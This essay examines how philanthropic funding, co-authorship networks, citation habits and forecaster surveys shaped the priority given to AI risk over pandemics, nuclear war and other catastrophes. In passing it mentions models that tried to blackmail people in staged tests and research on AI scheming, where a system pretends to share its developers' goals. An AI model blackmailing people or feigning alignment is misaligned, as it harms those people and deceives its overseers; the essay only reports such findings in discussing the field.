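Campos and Schiff estimate that Open Philanthropy's AI grants totaled $330 million up to 2023. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. The biosecurity fund's all-time total is a little over $260 million, according to Longterm Wiki's summary.

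Single AI grants are now as large as entire programmes for other risks. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research, about as much as it had given to all of biosecurity that year. It also committed $50 million over two years to Kairos, which supports university groups and helps people move into AI safety. That is $25 million a year, nearly as much as all of Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants in 2024.

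The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is even more focused on AI. In 2025 it recommended $34.2 million for 89 organisations, of which about 86% was for AI and 7% for biosecurity. Other catastrophic risks got 0.5%, and the rest went to causes such as forecasting and longevity. Many of the organisations do several kinds of work, so the true share for AI could be between 82% and 89%.

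### Why the totals disagree

Published figures for Open Philanthropy's AI spending in 2024 range from $46 million to $168 million. The lowest, in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), covers only technical research. A year earlier, Berger had put the same work at roughly $50 million. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, an outsider's estimate, gives $63.6 million. The highest figure adds security and "fieldbuilding", which means training people and starting organisations. Someone could therefore accurately quote $168 million to make AI look dominant or $46 million to make it look neglected.

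Late publication of grants has also misled people. *Historical EA funding data* (Rubens, 2025), posted in November, combined the records of several large funders and concluded that effective altruist giving had fallen steadily since 2022, with AI displacing global health. Commenters pointed out that the largest funder's database might be missing as much as half of its 2025 grants for catastrophic risks. The decline disappeared with better figures, and Rubens withdrew the conclusion. A newer site, announced in *EA Grants Database* (Foerster, 2026), had a similar gap at launch. A reader found that it listed no Coefficient Giving grants after September, although the funder had published some, and Foerster fixed the fault the same day.

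Coefficient Giving's database generally leaves out money it directs for donors other than Good Ventures, because it does not want to take credit for their gifts. Those donors supplied about 15% of Coefficient Giving's funds in 2024 and over $200 million in 2025. Berger has called the database "an increasingly inaccurate picture of our overall work".

Other money appears twice when funders' totals are added together. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals, got around 40–45% of its money from Open Philanthropy in 2022, so the grants it makes with that money are in both funders' totals.

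Yearly funding totals can also mislead, because a grant may be recorded in one year and spent over several. In 2021, Open Philanthropy gave an AI centre at Berkeley $11 million to spend over five years, and the records list all of it under 2021. The Future of Life Institute received cryptocurrency worth $665 million on paper that same year. One commenter on the funding overview guessed that it could be sold for $300 million and would last ten years. On that guess, a chart could show the same gift as either $665 million in one year or $30 million a year for a decade.

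These problems are too small to hide the main trend. AI and biosecurity were level in funding in 2019, and even the narrowest 2024 figure for AI is one and a half times the figure for biosecurity. But these problems do make small yearly changes meaningless, and any argument about whether other risks lost money depends on such changes.

### Did other risks lose money?

Rubens looked at this question briefly and found more money for AI than in the previous five years and about the same for other catastrophic risks. If so, the extra money for AI was not taken from the other risks. A reader objected that this did not match what was happening to the best-known organisations. ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a nuclear war or a giant eruption, "had to massively downsize". The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI),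 an American think tank, had shrunk. FHI had closed, though not explicitly for lack of money.

Both could be right, because Rubens's breakdown covered only Open Philanthropy's grants. Smaller organisations often depended on other donors, among them the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and there the figures do suggest a loss. According to the funding overview, AI received $13.2 million of the $19.9 million that the fund gave in 2024, which left $6.7 million for everything else. In 2025 the fund gave far more in total, but the amount left for everything else was

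34.2 − 29.4 = $4.8 million

Even if every doubtful grant is counted as non-AI, the 2025 figure is only $6.1 million. Two different people sorted the grants, so part of the fall may come from differences in how they classified them. Some grantees had also switched to AI work. When an organisation that used to study several disasters now mostly studies AI, it keeps its grant, but the money is counted as AI funding.

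The total for everything except AI can also stay steady while some subjects within it lose funding. Biosecurity makes up most of that total, so a modest rise there could offset the loss of almost all funding for volcanoes, nuclear winter and general research on catastrophes. Those smaller subjects received about a quarter as much as biosecurity by one breakdown of the 2019 figures, and about a sixteenth as much at the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025.

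Funding for biosecurity probably stagnated and then recovered. Open Philanthropy gave it $30 million in 2024, less than the whole movement gave it in 2019, even before adjusting for inflation. In 2025, funding for biosecurity and for AI both slightly more than doubled.

Global health has not lost out in the way Rubens first feared. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports $418 million in grants for 2025 and over $400 million in the first half of 2026. The commitment came from Coefficient Giving, whose expanding budget has let it raise AI's share without cutting global health, its largest alternative. Small organisations that study several disasters or less popular disasters have the best grounds for complaint, and they had few donors to begin with.

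### The FTX Future Fund

In February 2022, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX launched the Future Fund to support longtermist projects. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was an effective altruist who had said he wanted to give away almost everything he earned. Nick Beckstead, who had reviewed nanotechnology for Open Philanthropy, ran the fund.

By September the fund had committed more than $160 million. About $32 million of that, or a fifth, went to AI safety, according to an estimate based on the fund's list of grants. The rest went to causes including pandemic prevention, relations between great powers, better forecasting and effective altruism itself. The AI grants included $5 million for Elicit, a research tool, $1.5 million for theoretical work on alignment at Cornell and $490,000 for a student training programme.

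FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Many organisations had to return grants that they had received after 11 August. The larger loss was money that people had been counting on. One projection for 2023 had the Future Fund giving $200 million, as much as Open Philanthropy would give to longtermist causes, with other donors adding $54 million. The Future Fund's share of the expected total was

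200 ÷ (200 + 200 + 54) = 44%

The Long-Term Future Fund responded by raising its standards. Under the new standards, it would have rejected 28% of the grants it had made earlier in 2022.

AI's rank did not fall after the collapse, though it should have if donors' money had kept it near the top. Effective altruists' average rating of AI rose between the 2022 survey, which began within weeks of the bankruptcy, and the 2024 survey. Applications to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes about two-thirds of its grants for AI, also rose, from 69 a month in 2022 to 90 a month in the first part of 2023.

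This is weaker evidence than it looks. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, so interest in AI would probably have grown whatever happened to the money. Some of the extra applicants must have lost a Future Fund grant and needed another donor. Open Philanthropy still had several billion dollars to give, so anyone who wanted a career in AI safety had as much reason as before to stay on good terms with a large funder.

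The collapse hit pandemic prevention and other longtermist causes as well as AI, so it is little help in explaining why AI ranked above biosecurity. It is a better test of AI against global health, which the Future Fund did not support on any scale. AI rose relative to global health even after losing its new donor, which counts against the cruder version of the charge, that people claim to worry about AI for the money. But the fund operated for only nine months, too short a time for its grants to have changed many people's beliefs.

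FTX had also bought about $500 million of shares in Anthropic, roughly fifteen times what the Future Fund is thought to have given to AI safety. After the bankruptcy, FTX's managers sold the shares at a large profit to repay customers. Bankman-Fried's money may therefore have affected AI most by funding a company that develops it.

### Belief first, then money, then evidence

The first donors were persuaded of AI risk, or at least interested in it, before they gave money. MIRI depended on gifts from a few wealthy people, chiefly Peter Thiel, when an interest in superintelligence brought ridicule more often than status. Elon Musk made his 2015 gift after *Superintelligence* was published. The order is even clearer at Open Philanthropy, because the change of mind, the investigation and the grants all have dates.

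Conviction came before large sums, which is further evidence that the agenda did not grow up around the grants. Open Philanthropy ranked AI at or near the top from 2015 but spent about as much on biosecurity for years afterwards. In March 2025 Berger wrote that its spending on technical AI safety had been "too slow", which he blamed on the difficulty of hiring senior people and disappointment with what earlier grants had achieved.

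Berger's views changed late. He worked mostly on global health, and was at first sceptical that AI risk was as important or as tractable as his colleagues thought. In his 2026 letter he admits that every year he expected AI progress to slow down, and says that people who predicted powerful AI soon have been much more accurate than he was. A leader of the main funder could therefore doubt the case for a decade while his organisation paid for the work, which suggests that people there did not have to agree with the case.

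But the grants changed the evidence that people saw later. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to what became MATS, a training programme that a few people associated with Stanford were running as a side project. Its first cohort had five members. MATS now takes around 100 people at a time, and reports that over 80% of its former students work full-time in AI safety. A graduate choosing a career today finds a field with jobs, conferences and supervisors, and may reasonably take its size as a sign that the problem is serious. But the field grew partly because a donor had already judged the problem serious, so its size is only partly independent evidence for that judgement.

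Donors have also paid for much of the research. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) lists Cybench and LAB-Bench, tests of whether AI models can help with cyberattacks or dangerous biology, among the projects the funder has supported. Coefficient Giving also supports Epoch AI, which tracks how fast models improve. The same article argues that evidence now supports the theoretical case for AI risk, citing models that have crossed a developer's danger threshold or tried to blackmail people in staged tests. Berger's letter cites Epoch AI's index of model abilities as a sign that progress is not slowing. The Future Fund gave $250,000 to a survey that asked AI researchers when machines would outperform people.

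Paying for a measurement does not let a funder decide the result. Epoch AI's index would have flattened if models had stopped improving, and a model that knew no virology would have failed the biology tests. The more serious worry is that funding affects which studies exist. Donors who think AI is dangerous will pay researchers to look for deception in AI models, and the researchers will find some. Few donors are as eager to fund a search for reasons to worry less, and studies that nobody funds don't appear in the literature.

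Half of the argument, the claim that AI is becoming more capable, hardly depends on philanthropists, because companies spend far more on building models than donors spend on measuring them, and customers can see the results. Coefficient Giving mentions the companies' revenue and its staff's daily use of AI alongside formal tests. The other half, the claim that a capable AI might escape human control, depends much more on work these donors paid for, so outsiders have better reason to ask who else has checked it.

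### One main donor

In 2025 the main philanthropic funders of AI safety gave roughly $550 million, of which Coefficient Giving supplied about 70%. Both figures are rough, and some money may be counted twice. Funding looks less concentrated under a broader definition of the field. Coefficient Giving estimates that philanthropists gave $9–15 billion to climate work in 2023, about twenty times what AI safety received in 2024. That implies $450–750 million for AI safety, several times the $168 million that Open Philanthropy gave in 2024.

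Critics think a few rich people bought the field. Campos and Schiff write that the importance of Open Philanthropy's money is hard to overstate, because it let the funder express its "strategic preferences and ideology" through researchers, conferences, fellowships and new organisations. They also cite a complaint that AI safety is a "near-monoculture", which they trace partly to rationalist culture.

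The donors' defenders reply that the donors had no agenda of their own to advance. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, provide most of Coefficient Giving's money. In a conversation published by Stanford PACS, a centre that studies philanthropy, Tuna said that most people had advised the couple to follow their passions. They found this unhelpful and instead paid for research into which causes to support. Nothing suggests that they cared about AI takeover before their advisers did.

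I find the reply convincing about the donors' motives, but the complaint about effects still stands. Sincere donors can still produce a lopsided field, and the more they rely on advice, the more influence their few advisers have. Coefficient Giving accepts some of this. It says that it and Good Ventures provide "a concentrated share" of the money, asks other donors to correct its blind spots, and says it was glad that a smaller fund was backing technical research when Coefficient Giving itself was slow to do so.

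Good Ventures' preferences affect who takes part, because it chooses not to support some promising projects. Coefficient Giving's example is conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy. Many recipients also want most of their income to come from elsewhere, so each dollar they raise from another donor can bring in about one more from Good Ventures. This gives other donors a reason to fund the organisations that Good Ventures, the largest donor, already favours.

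If the funding discouraged criticism, it did so only on some questions. People in the field have argued publicly for years over whether Open Philanthropy, the main donor, made AI risk worse by granting $30 million to OpenAI. Critics say the grant sped up the development of dangerous AI. Defenders answer that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere and that the grant gave Open Philanthropy some say in how the company handled safety. Both sides assume that AI risk deserves the money, and people who doubt that are unlikely to be working in the field.

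### Does more money lower AI's priority?

The main funders expect to give about $1.8 billion to AI safety in 2026, more than three times as much as in 2025. By the neglectedness test, an extra dollar would now do less than a third as much good if nothing else had changed.

Coefficient Giving argues that transformative AI may arrive within a few years and that better models have made safety experiments more informative. Either change could justify the increase, but the organization does not say in its announcement whether the changes are large enough to offset a threefold rise in spending.

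It gives another reason, unrelated to the size of the danger. It expects a wave of new donors. Because organisations take time to grow, it argues for building up the field now so that they can spend that money well. This is sensible planning for anyone who already accepts the priority, but it makes an expected surplus of money a reason to give more today, when the neglectedness test would at first sight suggest giving less.

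### Money from AI companies

Much of the new money will come from wealth created by AI companies. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a January 2026 essay. The OpenAI Foundation, a charity that owns a large part of OpenAI, gave nothing to AI safety in 2025. It is expected to give about $250 million in 2026 to make society more resilient to AI, including through biosecurity. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post recruiting staff for Coefficient Giving, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years. Recruiters have reason to make the opportunity sound large, but even a tenth of that amount would transform the field.

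More donors do not necessarily bring more independent judgement. According to the same post, most of this money can't be spent until a tiny number of advisers find and check projects. A new member of Coefficient Giving's AI staff would probably direct over $30 million in the first year, as much as the organisation gave to all of biosecurity in 2024. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its investigator. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for a mathematician's new institute 12 days after their first conversation.

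The older donors have ties to the companies too. When Anthropic announced its first large investment round in 2021, it named Tallinn as the lead investor. It also listed Moskovitz, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and a Swiss charity now called Macroscopic Ventures. All four fund AI safety work today.

This creates a conflict of interest. Someone whose fortune is in AI shares makes money when AI companies grow, and would lose money if governments halted the most advanced research. Such a donor might prefer to fund technical work that makes AI products safer to sell rather than campaigns to stop building them. Researchers hoping for a grant might also hesitate to criticise the company that made their donor rich, even if nobody asks them to stay quiet.

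The conflict does not always decide what donors do. Tallinn's stated priorities for the Survival and Flourishing Fund include speed limits on AI development, committees that can veto it, and off-switches, all of which could cost an investor in AI companies a lot of money. Some of the new donors also held their views long before they had the money. Amodei was one of the three researchers whose judgement Karnofsky relied on in 2016, five years before Anthropic existed.

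Wealth from AI nevertheless makes AI's share of the money weaker evidence that the risk is serious. Early on, a large grant for AI meant that a donor who had made a fortune in software or online payments had compared several causes and chosen this one. A donor whose fortune comes from AI shares has the most to give when investors are most excited about AI. That timing is useful if the technology is dangerous, but the money would arrive at the same time if the danger were small.

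## Who cites and works with whom

A few donors pay for much of the research on AI risk, so a growing number of papers does not mean that more people have judged the danger independently. Co-authorship and citation records offer another way to check whether they have. If researchers who worry about AI mostly work with one another and rely on the same few sources, their agreement is weaker evidence than if the same number of people had reached it separately.

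### Measuring a preference for one's own kind

A co-authorship network links researchers who have written a paper together, and a citation network links papers to the earlier papers they cite. Homophily, the tendency to link with one's own kind, is usually measured as the share of links that stay inside a group. That share means little unless it is compared with the share expected by chance.

Suppose six researchers work on AI and four on pandemics. They could form 45 pairs, of which 15 would join two AI researchers and 6 would join two pandemic researchers. If they chose partners at random, about 21 ÷ 45 = 47% of links would be in-group. If the true figure is 80%, they have gone this far from chance towards complete separation:

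(80 − 47) ÷ (100 − 47) = 62%

The share of links that stay inside a group depends heavily on the groups' sizes. If 90 of 100 researchers work on AI, 82% of links would fall inside a group by chance, so an observed 83% would show almost no preference for one's own group.

### AI safety and AI ethics

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured the divide between AI safety and AI ethics, a neighbouring field that deals with present harms such as biased algorithms. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept those containing at least one of 216 keywords, such as "reward hacking" for safety or "algorithmic bias" for ethics. They then used a language model to discard those mainly about something else, which left 6,442 papers.

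Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by dividing its number of safety keywords by its total number of keywords. A score of 1 meant pure safety, 0 meant pure ethics, and anything in between was mixed. They scored each author the same way, across all of that author's papers. After dropping everyone with only one paper, they had 4,564 authors: 1,233 pure safety, 1,003 pure ethics and 2,328 mixed.

Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of links joined authors on the same side. The figure was 73.5% for links involving a safety author and 68.2% for those involving an ethics author. Randomised versions of the network almost never produced such high figures, but Roytburg and Miller do not say what percentage to expect by chance.

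Their results allow a rough estimate. For every 100 links between two safety authors, the percentages imply about 36 links across the divide and 77 between two ethics authors. Safety authors therefore account for about 55% of all the ends of links, and the in-group share expected by chance is

0.55<sup>2</sup> + 0.45<sup>2</sup> ≈ 51%

The observed 83% is about 65% of the way from there to complete separation.

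The divide is real, but the method exaggerates it. Authors get their labels from their papers, and co-authors share papers, so they tend to get the same label automatically. Imagine that everyone writes two papers, each equally likely to be about safety or ethics, with partners chosen at random. Two people who share a safety paper each have a 3/4 chance of ending up with the safety label, if a coin toss settles ties. Their labels will match

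(3/4)<sup>2</sup> + (1/4)<sup>2</sup> = 62.5%

of the time, though nobody prefers their own kind. Roytburg and Miller's check of shuffling the labels does not correct for this, because it breaks the connection between authors' labels and their papers.

Roytburg and Miller also describe the 83.1% as links between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics. By their definitions, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author cannot have written a paper together, because that paper would have made at least one of them mixed. The links across the divide must therefore involve mixed authors whom the study placed on one side. More than half of the authors were mixed, so many more people work on both subjects than the headline figure suggests.

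A few well-connected people link the two sides. The table shows how many of the shortest co-author chains between a safety author and an ethics author pass through them. The top 1% is about 46 people.

| Authors with the most links | Actual network | Labels shuffled | Links rearranged at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Top 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |

Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between the fields depends on a handful of brokers. But when the field labels are shuffled, 52.9% of the chains still pass through the top 1% of authors, so most of this dependence comes from how researchers generally collaborate. The divide between the fields adds about five percentage points to that share. Removing the 100 best-connected authors raised homophily from 83.1% to 85.8%, and removing 400 raised it to 90.7%.

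Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship because it shows direct collaboration, whereas a citation may be a compliment, a criticism or a formality. Co-authorship is a good measure of who works together but a weaker one of how a belief spread, because a student can come to fear AI takeover by reading *Superintelligence* without writing a paper with Bostrom. The safety keywords also include "jailbreaking" and "distributional shift", which interest many researchers who never think about takeover.

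Separate groups of people write about AI safety and AI ethics, but their papers have grown more alike over the years, mainly because safety papers have moved towards ethics. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) found this by comparing the titles and abstracts of 1,780 safety papers and 1,770 ethics papers. Both sets of papers now deal with opaque models, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suspect that AI writing tools are making all scientific prose more uniform, so part of the convergence may be only in the wording.

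### Counting papers on AI and on other risks

The number of AI safety papers has risen quickly, but most of the early growth had little to do with takeover. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) searched three databases and found a marked increase from 2015, the year of the Puerto Rico conference. Research on making AI systems explain their decisions contributed most to the increase. Two topics closer to takeover, reward hacking (a system exploiting flaws in how people score it) and interruptibility (whether people can switch it off), received much less attention. Juric and colleagues also note that MIRI had decided not to publish most of its work, so the count leaves out much of the work by some of the people who worried most.

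Newer figures combine safety and ethics. In the published version of their paper, Roytburg and Miller count 510 papers in 2020, 938 in 2022 and 1,871 in 2024. The conferences also grew over those years, so part of the increase would have happened even if interest had stayed the same.

Researchers comparing AI with other catastrophes need a collection of papers that covers them all. Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues (2024), in *Accumulating Evidence Using Crowdsourcing and Machine Learning*, describe one called TERRA, run by CSER in Cambridge. It began with a search of a large academic database for phrases such as "human extinction" and "global catastrophe". By August 2018, 51 people had read 10,001 of the results, mostly just the titles and abstracts, and 2,313 had been judged relevant by at least one reader. A machine-learning program trained on these judgements now selects new candidate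 papers every month, and people decide which to add.

When one reader called a paper relevant, another who read it had about an even chance of calling it irrelevant. Agreement was highest for biotechnology and also above average for AI, climate change, biological disasters and cosmic disasters, but not for war and terrorism or for geological disasters. By 2018, readers easily recognised AI as part of the subject, but no more easily than biotechnology. Shackelford and colleagues warn that researchers might neglect the less recognisable risks, though they allow that the recognisable ones may be bigger.

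Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) studied citations across these risks in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*. They took 3,437 documents and linked any two that cited the same source, a method called bibliographic coupling. The documents formed ten clusters, which Jehn and colleagues could broadly match to major risks. This suggests that specialists in each risk mostly read their own literature.

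No published study appears to have tested whether papers on AI risk cite their own field more than papers on pandemics, nuclear war or nanotechnology do, after allowing for chance. A researcher could start with the data Jehn and colleagues have released. For each risk and each year, they would compare the share of references that go to work on the same risk with that work's share of all the earlier papers available to cite. The dataset would have to include forum posts and reports, where much of the argument about AI first appeared.

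If authors put AI first after comparing the risks, their papers should also cite up-to-date research on pandemics and nuclear war. If they adopted that priority from others, their papers should mainly cite Bostrom, Yudkowsky and a few institutes, and give the other risks a sentence in the introduction.

### What researchers cite for their claims

*AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), a review from Karlsruhe and Fribourg, examines the arguments in papers on AI and existential risk. The reviewers searched two academic databases in September 2024, found 188 different papers, read 110 closely and kept 81. Calculations of when a catastrophe might happen, or how likely it is, were "very widespread". The reviewers argue that such numbers look objective and give their authors authority, even when the reasoning behind them is speculative. Almost none of the papers discussed the chips,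 money and political conditions that advanced AI would need.

At least four of the 81 papers, a small share, used the same survey of AI researchers to estimate when machines might match humans. That date is not an estimate of the chance of disaster, which is a separate step in the argument. The collection includes dissenters such as the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues that physical limits and falling research productivity will slow AI's growth.

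Bareis and colleagues are openly critical of the field, and they describe patterns more often than they count them. They included only peer-reviewed papers to get the most careful arguments, but AI safety researchers publish much of their work elsewhere. The review therefore shows that weak reasoning passes peer review in this area, but not how the movement's most influential writers argue.

Researchers who write about other catastrophes also repeat weak numbers. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 published claims about the probability of 13 kinds of hazard and found that researchers often kept citing poorly made estimates after better ones had appeared. One widely cited figure for supervolcanic eruptions is higher than most others, and volcanologists often consider it pessimistic. Several authors cite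 a 2006 working paper on the chance of human extinction that was never published and is no longer online. Since researchers who study volcanoes and researchers who study AI share this habit, it cannot by itself explain why AI came first.

### Forums, forecasts, papers and prizes

Citations show only part of how an idea spreads. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describe the wider culture of AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. According to Princeton CITP, the technology-policy centre where they worked, they looked at four practices that sustain it: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

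These practices can reinforce one another. Ahmed and colleagues imagine a computer science student who joins a club, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums and chooses a career to reduce AI risk. The student takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading safety papers posted on the same forums. Such readers can quote numbers from forecasts, and prizes direct newcomers to questions that insiders already think important. By the time the student writes a paper, most of their sources, colleagues and likely readers come from one community.

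This account helps explain a founder effect by showing how people who never met the founders could still learn their way of framing the subject. But the study doesn't measure how many people each channel persuaded, and it deliberately excludes other communities. Nuclear arms control has its own fellowships, journals and conferences, so a similar study might find much the same culture there.

### Is the field too insular?

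Critics think AI safety researchers have cut themselves off from people who could correct them. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a field whose members often live, work and socialise together in London or the San Francisco Bay Area. Many publish first on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum. To join the Alignment Forum, a person must earn the trust of existing members, and a job in alignment is not enough.

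David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish at ordinary machine-learning conferences. Some said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. This isolation affects interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Language-processing researchers complain that newcomers from AI safety ignore their literature and "rediscover" methods already published there.

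A more serious worry concerns research on scheming, where an AI system pretends to share its developers' goals. Transformer quotes critics who compare this work to research in the 1970s on teaching apes language, when sympathetic researchers read too much into what the animals did. The scheming papers come mostly from small, overlapping groups of authors who already expect very powerful AI soon. The critics want stricter experiments because they take the danger seriously.

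Defenders can reply that new fields always cite themselves. When only a few dozen people work on a question, they know one another and have nobody else to cite. Until recently most academics dismissed alignment as a fringe subject, so its researchers could not easily have found outside colleagues or reviewers. Formal publication is also slow for a field where companies keep releasing new models, since even a fast conference takes about three months to publish a paper. Mainstream machine-learning researchers also post papers online before review.

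I think this reply works for the early years and for self-citation in general. It does not excuse ignoring relevant existing work, which the language researchers say has happened. A better measure of insularity would therefore count the outside papers that authors should have cited and didn't. The reply also implies that inward citation should fall as a field grows, which someone could check year by year.

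Close ties have not produced complete agreement. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 people in the field about how AI might cause a catastrophe and what mistakes the community had made. The interviewer told them to give their own views and not defer to others. The most common answer was the standard takeover story, but some disputed its assumptions and instead feared a gradual loss of human influence or the collapse of institutions. The mistakes they named included insularity and a lack of independent thought. The sample is small and may not be typical, but such varied answers would be unlikely if people had simply copied one another.

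### Tracing one number back to its source

If many papers cite the same few sources, the reason may be an informational cascade, in which authors accept a claim because others have, or it may be that everyone has read the best evidence and cites it. Astronomers, for example, have good reason to repeat one another's asteroid counts. Co-authorship is just as ambiguous, because people may adopt their colleagues' beliefs or choose colleagues who already share theirs.

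A better test would follow a single estimate through the literature. FHI's 2008 survey in Oxford is a good place to start, because its median answers gave superintelligent AI and nanotechnology weapons the same 5% chance of wiping out humanity by 2100. The two figures came from one questionnaire at one conference, so any difference in how often people later repeated them cannot be due to the quality of the source. The test would have four steps:

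1. Collect the papers, reports, articles and forum posts that give either figure.
2. Record where each author found it, and follow the references back until they reach the survey or break off.
3. Compare the wording at each step. Authors may have changed "extinction" to "catastrophe", dropped the date or left out the organisers' warning about bias.
4. Note whether each author adds new evidence, disputes the figure or only repeats it.

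Researchers sometimes introduce errors when they cite earlier work. Beard, Rowe and Fox mistakenly say in the appendix to their review that the survey's AI figures had no time frame, although the organisers had asked about the years before 2100.

The trace would show how many independent judgements support a familiar figure. If forty documents give the 5% figure and 38 of them took it from the survey, directly or at second hand, a reader of all forty has seen at most three separate estimates. In a cascade, authors would keep repeating the figure after better estimates had appeared, and few would add evidence of their own. Under social amplification, the warnings attached to the figure would disappear as it passed from researchers to campaigners and journalists. If authors were comparing risks carefully, they would replace the old figure with better ones, including lower ones.

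Citation dates would help to separate the effect of attention from the effect of evidence. AI has advanced since 2008 and molecular nanotechnology has not, which is a good reason to quote the AI figure more often today. But if authors already strongly preferred the AI figure by 2010, before AI began to improve quickly, technical progress could not explain that preference.

A language model could do much of the sorting, with people checking samples. When Roytburg and Miller used one to decide which papers belonged in their study, its decisions matched those of their two human readers on 91% and 94% of a test sample. Finding out what convinced an author is harder, because a citation doesn't show that. Someone may begin to worry about AI after years of building it and then cite the survey because a reviewer wants a reference. Researchers would have to ask authors privately whether the number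 had changed their minds.

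## Estimates by insiders, domain experts and trained forecasters

Tracing citations can show that forty documents took an estimate from one survey, but not what their authors would have estimated independently. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, offered 169 people money to make their own estimates of the risks from AI, nuclear war and other threats. More than half were known for accurate forecasts of world events, not for any interest in human extinction. If AI ranks first only among people who learned about its risks from the founders' circle, these forecasters should have ranked another threat above it.

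### Ord's table

The best-known insider estimates come from Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who helped found effective altruism and worked at FHI. In *The Precipice* (2020), he put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 6. AI with goals that conflict with ours accounted for most of this, at 1 in 10. He put engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, and nuclear war and climate change at 1 in 1,000 each.

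*The Precipice* also says its figures are meant only "to show the right order of magnitude" (quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*). If each figure could be three times too high or too low, engineered pandemics could rank above AI, but nuclear war could not, because AI's figure is a hundred times larger.

*The Precipice revisited* (Ord, 2024) reviewed how the risks had changed. Climate risk had fallen as countries made progress on emissions and scientists found extreme warming less likely. The risk of nuclear war had risen because of the invasion of Ukraine and a possible new arms race. COVID-19 had exposed weak institutions but also sped up vaccine development. The public had become more aware of the dangers of AI. None of these changes is nearly large enough to close a hundredfold gap in risk.

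### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The institute's tournament ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 80 experts on various threats and 89 "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events up to two years ahead. Over four stages, participants made their own forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them. Each team also summarized its main arguments in writing.

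The organisers could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, so for distant dates they used "reciprocal scoring", in which participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say and earned more if they came close. The organisers gave further prizes for persuasive written arguments.

In the tournament, a catastrophe was defined as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining. The table compares the median forecasts with Ord's figures. Most of the forecasts come from Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute.

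| Threat | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 | Superforecasters: catastrophe by 2100 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Domain experts: extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 2.13% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 4% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.01% | 1% | 0.0018% | – |
| Other natural hazards | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.0043% | – |
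| All causes | About 17% | 9% | 1% | 6% |

Superforecasters gave AI a far lower chance of causing human extinction than the AI experts did, but they still ranked it as the most likely cause, about five times as likely as nuclear war. They ranked nuclear war first when counting all catastrophes above the threshold, with almost twice the probability they gave AI.

The trained forecasters' column is better for ranking the threats because the same people judged all of them. In the experts' column, AI experts judged AI and nuclear experts judged nuclear war, so AI could come first only because AI experts are more pessimistic than other experts. The pathogen figures are less reliable than the rest because they come from separate surveys. The organisers left pathogens out of the main tournament because the institute's funders worried that discussing them might spread dangerous ideas.

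Ord and the superforecasters both rank AI as the greatest risk, but Ord puts the ratio of AI risk to nuclear risk at 100 to 1, while the superforecasters put it at about 5 to 1. Hadshar writes that they agree on the ratios between risks, which is not true for this pair. The superforecasters also rank nuclear war second, well above engineered pathogens in third, which reverses Ord's order.

### How AI can rank first at such low odds

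The ranking depends only on the relative probabilities of the risks. Dividing all of Ord's probabilities by twenty would not change their order, and AI would still come first, at 0.5%. The absolute probabilities matter when choosing between working to prevent extinction and working on other problems, such as malaria.

The threshold explains why AI leads in one column and nuclear war in the other. The same rough division as for FHI's 2008 survey gives the superforecasters' chance that a catastrophe would end in extinction:

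- AI: 0.38% ÷ 2.13% = about 1 in 6
- nuclear war: 0.074% ÷ 4% = about 1 in 54
- engineered pathogens: 0.01% ÷ 0.8% = 1 in 80
- natural pathogens: 0.0018% ÷ 1% = about 1 in 560

The pattern is the same as in 2008, although these forecasters had quite different backgrounds.

Which threat is worse then depends on whose lives count. Assume 8 billion people, and suppose that catastrophes short of extinction kill exactly 10% of them, the least that qualifies. The superforecasters' medians imply these expected deaths:

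AI: 0.38% × 8 billion + 1.75% × 0.8 billion ≈ 44 million

nuclear war: 0.074% × 8 billion + 3.93% × 0.8 billion ≈ 37 million

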